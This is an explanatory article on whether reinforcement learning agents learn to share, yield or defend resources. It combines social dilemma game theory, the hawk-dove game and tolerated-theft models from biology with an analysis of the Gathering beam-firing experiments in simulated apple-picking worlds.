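# Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Share and Yield Resources

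## What does it mean for a learning agent to share, yield or defend?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Research on conflict over resources mostly uses small simulated worlds, often grids where agents move around, pick apples and temporarily knock one another out of play. When two agents seek the same apples, they may fight over them, divide them or trade for them, or one may let the other eat. Researchers build these worlds to model how people and animals use fisheries, pastures and territories, and to learn how artificial agents behave toward one another.

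### Learning from reward

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the coloured squares in front of it, and picks an action, such as turning left. The world then changes, and the agent receives a reward, perhaps 1 for an apple and 0 for an empty square. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained their agents with the deep Q-network, a common method that does not refer to rivals or fairness. The network estimates how much reward will follow from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep finding alternatives. The algorithm then moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the estimated value of the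 best next action.

The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is its discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values future rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the immediate reward, while a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. The discount factor matters in contests over food because driving a rival away takes time now and brings its benefit later. If a fight secures an apple 25 steps from now, that apple is worth 0.78 of an immediate one when γ is 0.99, but 0.07 when γ is 0.9.

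### Several learners in one world

The standard mathematical description of such a world is a Markov game. In words: several agents act at the same moment, their joint action and the present state determine the chances of each next state, and every agent collects a reward of its own. In one line of notation:

M = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, {rᵢ}, γ)

N is the number of agents, and S is the set of possible states, each of which specifies the position of every agent and apple. Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i, and Oᵢ is what that agent can observe, usually only part of the state. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained could see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. T gives the probability of each next state, and rᵢ is agent i's reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

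The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one learn independently, updating its policy from its own rewards and treating the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so that environment keeps changing. Suppose one agent has found that walking to a certain patch yields five apples, and then a second agent learns to fire at visitors. The same walk now yields nothing, although the rules of the game haven't changed. In Murphy's formal description, the transition probabilities that one agent faces are an average over the other agents' policies, so they shift whenever those policies do. The others may also be changing their policies in response to the agent itself. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this "endogenous non-stationarity" and argue that the harder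 an agent exploits the habits of others, the faster it gives them reason to change those habits.

Learning of this kind may not converge. Murphy notes that even in a one-shot game with two players and two actions, two agents that each adjust their policy towards higher reward may cycle forever. If they do converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for both players.

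### The payoffs of a social dilemma

Game theorists describe the conflict between individual and common interest with a much smaller object, a table for two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs fill it. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work, count the game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

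1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear, while Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game, involves only greed. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

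| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two tables differ only in the payoffs to a player who meets a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fighting back earns 1 and giving way earns 0, so a self-interested player fights. Chicken swaps these payoffs, and that one-point change in each is enough to make the same player yield. The sign of P − S therefore determines whether a self-interested player should yield to a defector.

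The third condition fails when two agents are only dividing a fixed amount of food. If they split ten apples evenly, each gets 5, and if one seizes them all, the payoffs are 10 and 0. Twice 5 is no more than 10 plus 0, so the condition isn't met. A contest over a resource is a social dilemma in this sense only if taking everything also reduces the total payoff, for example by using up time in a fight or preventing the apples from growing back.

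With more than two agents, the payoffs become averages that depend on how many agents cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, uses this version. The payoff when everyone cooperates must be higher than the payoff when everyone defects, and higher than a cooperator's payoff among defectors. Fear then means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

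### From a long game to a small table

An agent in a grid game takes hundreds of small actions, and no single one of them is "defect". It may step aside for a rival at one moment and block its path at the next. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) says that agents in these games have to learn "when and where to cooperate, not just whether to". Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, and they estimate the small payoff table by experiment.

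In Gathering, for example, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with two hits of a beam. Agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals seldom fired, so the researchers treated their policies as cooperators. They treated the aggressive policies that emerged from training with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then drew policies from both groups, played them against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of the payoff matrix: two cooperators for R, two defectors for P, and one of each for S and T. They repeated this until the average rewards stabilized.

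Formally, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. The game qualifies if the measured R, P, S and T satisfy the four conditions from some starting states. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition and extends it to agents whose payoffs differ.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) reports these payoffs for a game played by two agents on a five-by-five grid. The agents can catch a stag together for 25 points each, pick a plant for 2, or meet the stag alone and lose 1. The hunting policies came from agents first trained in a version where plants were worth nothing, and the foraging policies came from ordinary training. In one variant, over 5,000 episodes, two hunters averaged about 15.3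 points each (R) and two foragers about 2 (P). When a hunter was paired with a forager, the hunter averaged less than 0.5 (S) and the forager about 2 (T). R is far above T, so there is no greed, but P exceeds S, so there is fear. Game theorists call this pattern a Stag Hunt.

The rules award 25 points for a joint hunt, but the hunters averaged 15.3, so the payoff table reflects how well these particular policies carried out their plan as well as what the rules reward. It does not show how hard each plan is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is a more difficult skill than picking apples, as Leibo and colleagues point out, so a peaceful agent may simply not have learned to aim yet.

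A game can also look like a social dilemma but fail the test. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the rewards of cooperators and defectors in every mix of the two. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only while some are left. This game passed, because each agent did better by defecting and every additional cooperator raised the total reward. The game that failed was Externality Mushrooms, in which red mushrooms reward only the eater, green ones reward everybody, and eating either kind makes more of it grow. Agents with ordinary training ate almost only red mushrooms, although green ones would have brought each of them more reward in the long run. Their apparent selfishness was therefore a failure to learn what was in their own interest.

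Policies range from never firing the beam to firing it constantly, and the formal definition classifies them using a measured behaviour and two thresholds. If the measure is aggressiveness, such as beam shots per step while both agents are in play, policies below the lower threshold cooperate, policies above the upper one defect, and those in between are classed as neither. The label therefore depends on the measure. An agent that never fires but strips every patch bare counts as cooperating if the measure is beam shots, but as defecting if it is apples left to regrow. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" differently, to mean the process by which a society selects among possible equilibria, a process that may include competition.

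### Five behaviours around one apple patch

An agent called Red is standing in a patch of ten apples when another, called Blue, walks up. Either could remove the other by firing a beam, but neither does, and Blue later eats apples from the patch. Judged by the number of beam shots, this scene is completely peaceful, whichever of the following behaviours produced it.

Red and Blue may not have been competing. If apples grow back faster than the two agents can pick them, Blue's arrival doesn't reduce Red's harvest. Alternatively, Red may never have learned what the beam is useful for. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes such a period early in training, in a game where a group of agents harvested a common stock of apples. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were abundant, and the agents found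 no benefit in tagging one another and soon stopped. The paper's measure of peace rose steadily during this period and fell later, when the agents had learned to compete for scarce apples.

Sharing is a result in which Red and Blue each end up with part of the patch, such as six apples and four, however they got there. The literature often conflates this result with the behaviour that led to it. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, for example, describes a standard game as a choice between agents that "coexist and share resources" and agents that use aggression to monopolise them. But two agents can coexist without fighting and one can still end up with all the apples.

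Red yields if it lets Blue have apples that Red holds or could contest. Red might walk away, or it might stay without using the beam while Blue is in range. Yielding may lead to sharing, but if Red leaves as soon as it sees Blue, and Blue eats all ten apples, the two agents haven't shared them.

In an exchange, Blue must give Red something in return for the apples, such as a second patch or another kind of food, and Red's leaving the apples must depend on that return. If Red would leave them anyway, it has made a concession, and anything it receives from Blue may be a coincidence.

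Red may learn to harvest slowly because this keeps a patch productive, whether or not Blue benefits. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, apples regrow faster when more of them hang nearby, and a patch picked clean stays bare until the episode ends. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest slowly enough for the apples to keep regrowing. If Red does the same and Blue eats the apples it leaves, an observer may mistake Red's restraint for sharing. Red could also harvest slowly while chasing Blue away.

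Rewards alone do not show who gave way, either. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Someone comparing only their prison terms would wrongly conclude that the defector was the generous one.

An agent concedes, as defined above, when it has a resource or could fight for it, and its rival gets it. This implies no kindness, fear or respect for property. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had no internal variables that correspond directly to such things as trust or concern for others. The agents did have a cost of defence, which is everything an agent gives up to keep a rival away. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, tagging brings no direct reward or penalty to either side,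 so this cost consists of the apples an agent fails to pick while it chases and aims. An agent may let a rival eat because it would give up more by chasing than by losing the apples, a pattern known in animals and people as tolerated theft. That agent has conceded as fully as one trained to value its rival's meals.

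## When is it cheaper to give up a resource than to defend it?

The idea that an animal should guard food only when the benefit is worth the effort comes from the study of birds. By the early 1960s, ornithologists had described many kinds of territory, from a few feet of bare ground around a nest to areas large enough to feed a brood, and they disagreed about why these had evolved. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, Brown (1964) proposed that territorial behaviour depends on two conditions. First, there must be competition, which exists whenever there is less of something necessary than would suit all the animals that use it. Second, the resource must be economically defendable, meaning that an animal gains more by holding it than it loses by keeping others away.

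### Competition is not enough

Brandt's cormorants nest on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast of North America and take all their food from the sea. No bird can keep others out of open water, however strong the competition for fish, so the cormorants defend only the small area around the nest. In Brown's example of the sage grouse, a male could in principle guard a feeding area for its young, but food isn't short in the breeding season, so guarding it would waste time and energy. Brown described such food as physically but not economically defendable. The males instead fight over small display grounds, where females come to choose a mate.

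For Brown, the drawbacks of defending a resource were lost time, energy and opportunities, and the risk of injury. Biologists still use much the same list. *Good guardian, bad parent*, a study of Darwin's finches, names patrolling, advertising ownership, fighting, exposure to predators and time away from other activities.

Defence should therefore be most common when food is neither very scarce nor very plentiful, as *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* explains. When food is sparse, a bird needs an area too large to clear of competitors. When food is extremely abundant, chasing others wastes energy the bird could spend feeding or resting. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* describes two thresholds of resource density, with territorial behaviour only between them. On this account, growing scarcity makes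 animals more aggressive at first, but less aggressive beyond a certain point.

Brown held that the benefits of defending a territory must outweigh the drawbacks for the individual, whatever the effect on the population. Some biologists had argued that territories evolved because they stop a species from outgrowing its food supply. Brown objected that neighbours who defended nothing would benefit equally, so the genes for defending would not spread. The same objection applies to independent learners, because a benefit that goes to everyone gives such an agent no particular reason to defend or not to.

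### The hawk-dove game

Fighting harms an animal only if its rival fights back, so an animal's best choice depends on what the others do. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed this with two strategies. A hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. V is the value of the resource, and C is the loss from being beaten in an escalated fight. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining V or losing C, and two doves each have an even chance of getting V, which on average is the same as dividing it. The table gives the row player's average payoff.

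| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

If V is greater than C, a hawk does better than a dove against either opponent, and everyone fights. If C is greater than V, the best reply to a hawk is to back down, and the best reply to a dove is to escalate. A population made up entirely of either type is then unstable, because a newcomer of the other type would do better. To find the stable mixture, let p be the proportion of hawks. The average payoffs are:

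hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

dove: (1 − p)V/2

Neither strategy has an advantage when their payoffs are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V/2 = 0, which simplifies to p = V/C.

Suppose the resource is worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 6. Two hawks then average −2 each, two doves average 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. At equilibrium, one third of the players are hawks. A dove meets another dove two thirds of the time, so it earns 0.67 on average, and a hawk earns the same. If everyone played dove, each would earn 1. Two hawks meet in one encounter out of nine, but the losses from those fights equal a third of the total value of the contested resources.

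Everyone is better off at this equilibrium when the cost of a fight, C, is higher. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) gives the average payoff as (1 − V/C)(V/2). With V still at 2, the payoff rises from 0.33 when C is 3 to 0.9 when C is 20, because far fewer players risk a fight. *Energy, space and competition* (2026) reports a similar result from a quite different model, which simulates male camelids (members of the camel family) that gain energy from their territories and lose it in confrontations. Almost all the males gained more energy than they spent when the resource was moderately rich and confrontations took a great deal of energy.

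In the notation of social dilemmas, R is V/2, T is V, S is 0 and P is (V − C)/2, so P is lower than S exactly when C is greater than V. The game narrowly fails the third condition for a social dilemma, that 2R is greater than T + S, because the two are equal whenever players divide a fixed amount of food.

When C is greater than V, there are also two equilibria in which one side always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) points out that these equilibria avoid every fight but are unequal. In the example, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. The dove can't do better by fighting back, because it would then get −2 on average. The two rivals need some way to settle who plays which role, such as who arrived first or who is stronger.

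The table's score of 0 for a dove that retreats is an assumption, and changing it can reverse the result. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated thousands of contests in which an animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for serious injury, and lost nothing for retreating unhurt. An animal that avoided serious injury also earned up to 20 points for the time and energy it saved by ending the contest early. Against a hawk, another hawk averaged −19.5, while a strategy called Mouse, which fled at the first dangerous attack, averaged 19.5. But they noted that Hawk would become the best strategy if retreating carried the same penalty as serious injury. Animals can back down because they will have other chances to mate. An agent with a second apple patch nearby is in a similar position, but an agent with access to only one patch has much more to lose by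 leaving.

Maynard Smith and Price also considered contests in which neither side can injure the other. Whoever waits longer wins, and both lose something by waiting. No fixed limit on waiting is stable, because a rival willing to wait slightly longer would win. At equilibrium, waiting times vary, and each contestant has a constant chance of giving up at any moment. A contestant that quits at once gets 0, and every other waiting time used at equilibrium must give the same average result, so waiting uses up the entire value of the resource on average. This case matters for grid games, where a beam often does no lasting damage and the main loss in a dispute is time.

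### Why a hungry rival fights harder

In the basic hawk-dove game, the resource is worth the same to both sides. The theory of tolerated theft starts instead from the observation that a meal is worth less to an animal that has already eaten. The archaeologist Glynn Isaac, who wrote about food sharing in human evolution in 1978, had described sharing among chimpanzees as tolerated scrounging. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones developed the idea in *A selfish origin for human food sharing* (1984) and *Tolerated Theft* (1987).

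*Gifts given, gifts taken* (Winterhalder, 1997) explains why a forager may give up some of the food it finds. Food comes in natural units, or packets, and some packets are more than one forager can eat at once. As the finder fills up, each further portion is worth less to it, while a companion who found nothing that day would get far more from the same portion. The finder therefore has little reason to defend the remainder against a companion who has a strong reason to fight for a share.

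A simple model sets the value of food to the square root of its quantity, so 9 units are worth 3 and 4 units are worth 2. A holder of 9 units that gives up 3 loses 0.55 in value, because the remaining 6 are worth 2.45. A rival that had nothing gains 1.73 from those 3 units. If fighting over them would reduce each side's value by 1, the fight would be worthwhile only for the rival. The table shows the transfer one unit at a time.

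| Unit handed over | Holder loses | Rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 3rd | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4th | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 5th | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The two sides have equally strong reasons to fight over the fifth unit. If they could divide the food more finely, the transfer would stop at 4.5 units each. The total value would have risen from 3 to 4.24, although neither side was trying to increase it.

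The difference can be much greater with real food. Jaeggi and Gurven (2018), in *Food-Sharing Models*, work through the case of a peccary, a pig-like animal that Ache foragers hunt in Paraguay. They assume that each additional kilogram of meat is worth less to the person who has it. An owner of the whole carcass then loses the equivalent of 102 kilocalories by giving away the first kilogram, while someone with no food gains 6,172 by receiving it. In their hawk-dove game with these unequal values, the owner does best to play dove and the hungry latecomer to play hawk, and neither has to attack or even threaten the other. Open conflict becomes likely only when the portion is worth about the same to both.

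Guarding food can also cost the owner feeding time, even if no fight breaks out. Moore (1984), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Sharing*, observed that a chimpanzee on guard against an attack may keep its meat but get no opportunity to eat it. Handing over a piece may let it eat the rest in relative peace.

Winterhalder's *A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996) derives several predictions from the falling value of each further portion:

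- **Packet size.** Packets of intermediate size are the most likely to attract tolerated theft. A small packet leaves its finder hungry, with every portion still worth defending. A very large one may hold more than everyone present can eat, so there is nothing to contest.
- **Unequal division.** The packet is more likely to be divided unequally than equally, because the two sides rarely start with the same amount of other food. If the rival in the square-root example already has 3 units of its own, the two sides reach equality at 6 units each. Only 3 units change hands, and the holder keeps two thirds of the packet.
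- **Group size.** The division depends on how many others want a share, and tolerated theft is most likely in small groups. With two empty-handed rivals instead of one, the holder of 9 units would end up with 3. Its loss would rise from 0.88 to 1.27, giving it more reason to resist.

These predictions depend on the shape of the value curve. Gurven (2004), in *To give and to give not*, states the underlying rule that the owner should give up portions when the losses from defending them would exceed the gains from eating them. He warns that this explanation is unlikely to hold if the owner controls who receives a share, or if each further portion is worth at least as much as the last, for example because the owner can trade the surplus.

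### The calculation for a learning agent

Gurven's warning applies to most artificial agents. In a typical apple game, every apple brings a reward of 1, so an agent that has already eaten nine gains as much from the next apple as an agent that has eaten none. The square-root argument therefore doesn't carry over to these games unless their designers build hunger into the reward.

Time can have a similar effect. If an agent can pick only one apple per step, it has to wait nine steps to pick the tenth apple in a patch. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that apple is worth 0.39 at the outset, while the first is worth 1 to whoever picks it now. With γ at 0.99, the tenth is still worth 0.91, so a large patch loses little of its value. Any apples the agent can't reach before the episode ends are worth nothing to it.

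The general rule for an agent that maximises its own discounted return is to defend only if:

B > c + f

B is the extra discounted reward the agent can expect from defending, allowing for the chance that the attempt fails. It is also what the agent loses by letting the rival stay. The direct loss, c, includes any penalty for using the beam and any expected loss from being hit in return. The forgone reward, f, is what the agent would have collected during the steps it spends defending. Together, c and f make up the total loss from defending.

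Suppose Red needs ten steps to chase Blue away and picks nothing in that time. Blue then stays away for 25 steps. Using the beam lowers Red's total discounted reward by 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The table compares three levels of food.

| Food | Red's apples per step, alone | Red's apples per step, with Blue | B | c + f | Defend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 1.07 | No |
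| Moderate | 1 | 0.6 | 8.04 | 6.24 | Yes |
| Plentiful | 1 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 9.11 | No |

These made-up numbers reproduce the pattern that biologists expect in birds. When food is plentiful, Blue hardly affects Red's harvest, and Red loses ten steps of good picking during a chase. When food is sparse, Blue takes a large share of Red's harvest, but the harvest is too small to make up for what Red loses by using the beam.

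The result for sparse food depends entirely on that charge. Without it, the cost of defence falls to 0.57, and Red should attack. Birds stop fighting over food when it becomes too sparse, but there may be no such limit for agents in the game of Perolat and colleagues, where tagging carries no charge. Sparse food could still discourage a chase if it spread the agents out and made rivals harder to reach.

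The discount factor can also change the answer. With γ at 0.9 and moderate food, the forgone reward is 3.91 and B is only 1.29, so Red should let Blue eat even if firing the beam carries no penalty. With γ back at 0.99, Red should also let Blue eat if the chase has only a 50% chance of working, since B falls to 4.02. If a third agent takes Blue's place as soon as Blue leaves, Red's harvest doesn't improve, so B is zero.

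Counting only the immediate contest can understate the benefit of defence. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, modelled owners that differ in their willingness to defend and thieves that can find out which owners are dangerous. Thieves evolved to be cautious, which made aggression more beneficial to owners and so favoured still more caution. This feedback could maintain ownership even when an owner's attack did little or nothing to stop the theft in progress. For a learning agent, B should in principle include the reward it keeps because Blue stays away in future. An independent learner cannot plan for this, and Blue may need many episodes to become cautious.

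An agent can also benefit from giving food away when it could keep the food without having to defend it. Mazzolini and Celani (2019), in *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, analysed a Markov game based on vampire bats, which share blood with roost-mates that failed to feed. In each round, one of two players gathers a meal and either splits it evenly or keeps the larger part. A player that receives too little becomes exhausted and gathers nothing when its turn comes. Neither player can fight, and each maximises only its own discounted return.

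In one version of the game, both players are equally likely to gather, and a selfish player keeps the whole meal, worth 1. If both always split, each earns 0.5 per round, for a return of 0.5/(1 − γ). A player that keeps everything gets 1 straight away but leaves its partner exhausted. With probability one half, the partner gathers next and finds nothing, and both players stay exhausted for good. Keeping everything therefore returns 1/(1 − γ/2), and splitting returns more once γ exceeds 2/3. This result holds only when the food supply is large enough that half a meal keeps the partner healthy, but small enough that the selfish player's leftovers do not.

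Mazzolini and Celani describe a different reason for sharing than tolerated theft does. Defending food places no burden on their players, who share because a healthy partner will feed them later. An agent that gives up food in an experiment may be responding to either incentive, so yielding alone doesn't prove that defence was too great a burden.

### What a learner may not know

Winterhalder distinguishes models of circumstance, which describe when a behaviour is beneficial, from models of mechanism, which explain how it comes about. The inequality B > c + f is a model of circumstance. An agent that knows all three quantities can use it to find the better choice, but a learning agent starts out knowing none of them.

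Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that two animals will usually settle a dispute without escalating if they know which of them has the advantage, but that serious fights occur when this information is imperfect. In Moore's account, a chimpanzee with meat has to judge how much its rival loses by begging and by fighting, so that it can give way just before an attack. Moore supposed that an animal beaten for keeping food would quickly learn to share.

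An apple-picking agent picks apples constantly, so it soon has a good estimate of the reward it forgoes by stopping to chase a rival. It is likely to take longer to estimate B, because it must first drive a rival away, which may take a long series of well-aimed moves that it rarely makes by chance. It must then connect those moves with a better harvest many steps later. Until it has learned both quantities, it may leave a rival alone even where the inequality favours attack.

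An agent may also be unable to see how much the food is worth to its rival. Tolerated theft depends on hungry animals fighting harder and on owners expecting them to. In a game that shows only positions and apples, Red can't see how long Blue has gone without eating, and under a standard reward, that time wouldn't change how much an apple is worth to Blue.

The hawk-dove equilibrium is also hard to apply to two neural networks training together, because they are not a population. Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that strategies are inherited and that selection adjusts their frequencies across a population. A proportion of one third hawks can mean that a third of the animals always fight, or that every animal fights a third of the time. Two networks may settle into fixed roles, with one always giving way, or they may keep changing in response to each other, which Murphy notes can happen with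 simple learners.

Natural selection also favours animals that leave more offspring than others do, so an animal can benefit just by keeping a rival from breeding. Brown thought some large territories might persist for this reason alone, even where food was ample, because the owners bred and the birds they excluded did not. An agent rewarded only for the apples it collects benefits from a rival's failure only if it then collects more apples itself.

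## Do agents attack rivals when food is scarce?

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a reward of 1 for each apple they ate and no reward or penalty for firing the beam or being hit by it. Removing a rival can therefore benefit an agent only by letting it eat more apples. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, and measured how often the agents learned to fire.

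### The Gathering experiment

When an agent picks an apple, the apple disappears and returns after a fixed delay. A longer delay makes food scarcer. At each step, an agent can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. Two hits from the beam remove an agent for a fixed period.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is small by current standards, and a discount factor of 0.99. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The agents chose every action at random at first, and the proportion of random actions fell steadily to one in ten. Both agents therefore often fired at random early in training, and had to learn whether firing helped them.

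The researchers measured aggression as beam shots per step while both agents were in play. This measure counts attempts, so an agent that fires constantly and misses gets a high score.

Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose. In the richest settings, apples returned faster than one agent could pick them, so a rival took nothing the agent could have used.

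Birds also stop defending food when it is very sparse, but agents in Gathering showed no sign of doing the same. Firing the beam carries no penalty, and an agent doesn't have to go far to find its rival because both have to keep returning to the same place for apples.

### Why longer removals encourage attacks

Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict-cost", which is misleading if read as the cost of defence. A higher cost of fighting makes fights rarer in the hawk-dove game, but a higher "conflict-cost" made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because the victim bears the loss while the attacker gets more time alone with the apples. The attacker loses the time it spends aiming, and a longer removal doesn't add to that.

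A simple calculation shows when an attack is worthwhile. Suppose an agent needs a steps to land two hits and picks nothing in the meantime. Its rival then disappears for N steps. Let u be the number of apples the agent picks per step when alone, and s the number it picks when the rival is there. Over the whole period of a + N steps, attacking yields uN apples and leaving the rival in peace yields s(a + N). Ignoring discounting, attacking is better if:

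uN > s(a + N), which is the same as N > a × s/(u − s)

If two foragers split limited food evenly, s is half of u and the condition becomes N > a, meaning the removal must last longer than the aiming. If the rival reduces the agent's harvest by a tenth, the removal must last more than nine times as long as the aiming. If food is so plentiful that s equals u, the condition can't be met, however long the removal lasts.

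The condition N > a does not include the total amount of food, so once the agents are competing for every apple, making apples even scarcer doesn't change the break-even point. Agents may lose less by aiming when apples are scarcer, though, because an agent waiting beside a bare patch has nothing else to do.

More rivals make an attack less attractive. If k agents divide the food evenly, removing one raises each survivor's share only from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), and the condition becomes N > (k − 1)a. All the survivors gain equally, although only the attacker has to aim.

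The same model shows when the victim should fight back. Assume apples arrive at one per step, aiming takes ten steps, and each agent attacks again whenever its rival returns. If both attack, neither picks apples while aiming, and each is equally likely to win. The table gives an agent's average harvest per step.

| Length of removal | Both peaceful (R) | Attacks a peaceful rival (T) | Is attacked and stays peaceful (S) | Both attack (P) |
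|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 15 steps | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 40 steps | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With removals of 5 steps, attacking is a waste of time whatever the other agent does. At 15 steps, attacking a peaceful rival pays, but the victim does better to put up with it than to fight back, as in Chicken. At 40 steps, fighting back pays as well, and the payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Longer removals even make mutual aggression less wasteful in this model, because the agents spend less of their time aiming. (As in the hawk-dove game, the third condition for a social dilemma is only a tie here. It would hold if a lone agent let some apples go unpicked.)

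In the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues measured, Gathering was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma when it met the conditions for a social dilemma. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that chance. Yielding to an attacker was therefore usually worse than fighting back, whereas in the hawk-dove game yielding is better when injuries outweigh the value of the resource.

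### Aggression as a skill

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game the same and changed the agents. A higher discount factor made agents more aggressive, which they attribute to the delay between firing the beam and collecting the extra apples. When apples were extremely abundant, even agents with high discount factors stayed peaceful. In the break-even calculation, with ten steps of aiming and an even split, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the shortest worthwhile removal only from 11 steps to 12. At 0.9, no removal is long enough, because all the food after the tenth step is worth 35% of the discounted total, while half of the food from the beginning is worth 50%.

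Giving agents more stored experience had the opposite effect. A deep Q-network learns from random samples of a record of past steps, replacing the oldest steps with new ones once the record is full. Agents that kept one million steps were less aggressive than agents that kept 100,000. The researchers' explanation is that more experience of a rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim. In the model, dodging increases a, so fewer attacks are worthwhile.

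A larger record also contains older data, from a time when the rival behaved differently. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), which used another algorithm to train agents on a version of Gathering, warns that such outdated data can confuse agents that learn side by side. The agents with larger records may therefore have been slower to learn to attack, whether or not they had become better at dodging.

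Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive at every level of scarcity tested. Attacking is harder to learn than peaceful foraging. To collect apples, an agent needs to know where they are and can nearly ignore its rival, while to attack, it has to track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. A small network may therefore learn to forage peacefully even where attacking would bring more apples. The researchers do not conclude that more capable agents are more hostile by nature.

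A second game, Wolfpack, supports this reading because cooperation is the harder policy there. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when either touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are in range. Some pairs learned to find each other before hunting together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Both strategies require a wolf to account for its partner's position, which a lone hunter can ignore. Larger networks hunted alone less often in Wolfpack, although they attacked more often in Gathering.

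Payoffs alone can't explain this reversal, since both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas. A higher discount factor, by contrast, led to more defection in both. The difficulty of each policy is the most natural explanation for the network results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The firing rate includes misses, so it doesn't show whether the larger networks aimed better.

Results from other games also suggest that agents can fail to learn behaviour that is rewarding but difficult. Yasir and colleagues trained pairs of agents in eight versions of their stag-hunting game, with five runs in each. In one group of versions, both agents ended up picking plants, although hunting together would have brought them much more reward. Like the lone wolves, they learned the policy that didn't depend on a partner.

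*The Cell Must Go On* (2025) studied agents in Agar.io, a game in which cells grow by eating pellets and smaller cells. One agent learned to avoid an aggressive opponent while collecting many pellets. The same kind of agent failed to eat an opponent that posed no threat. An observer who saw only this second contest might have mistaken that failure for tolerance.

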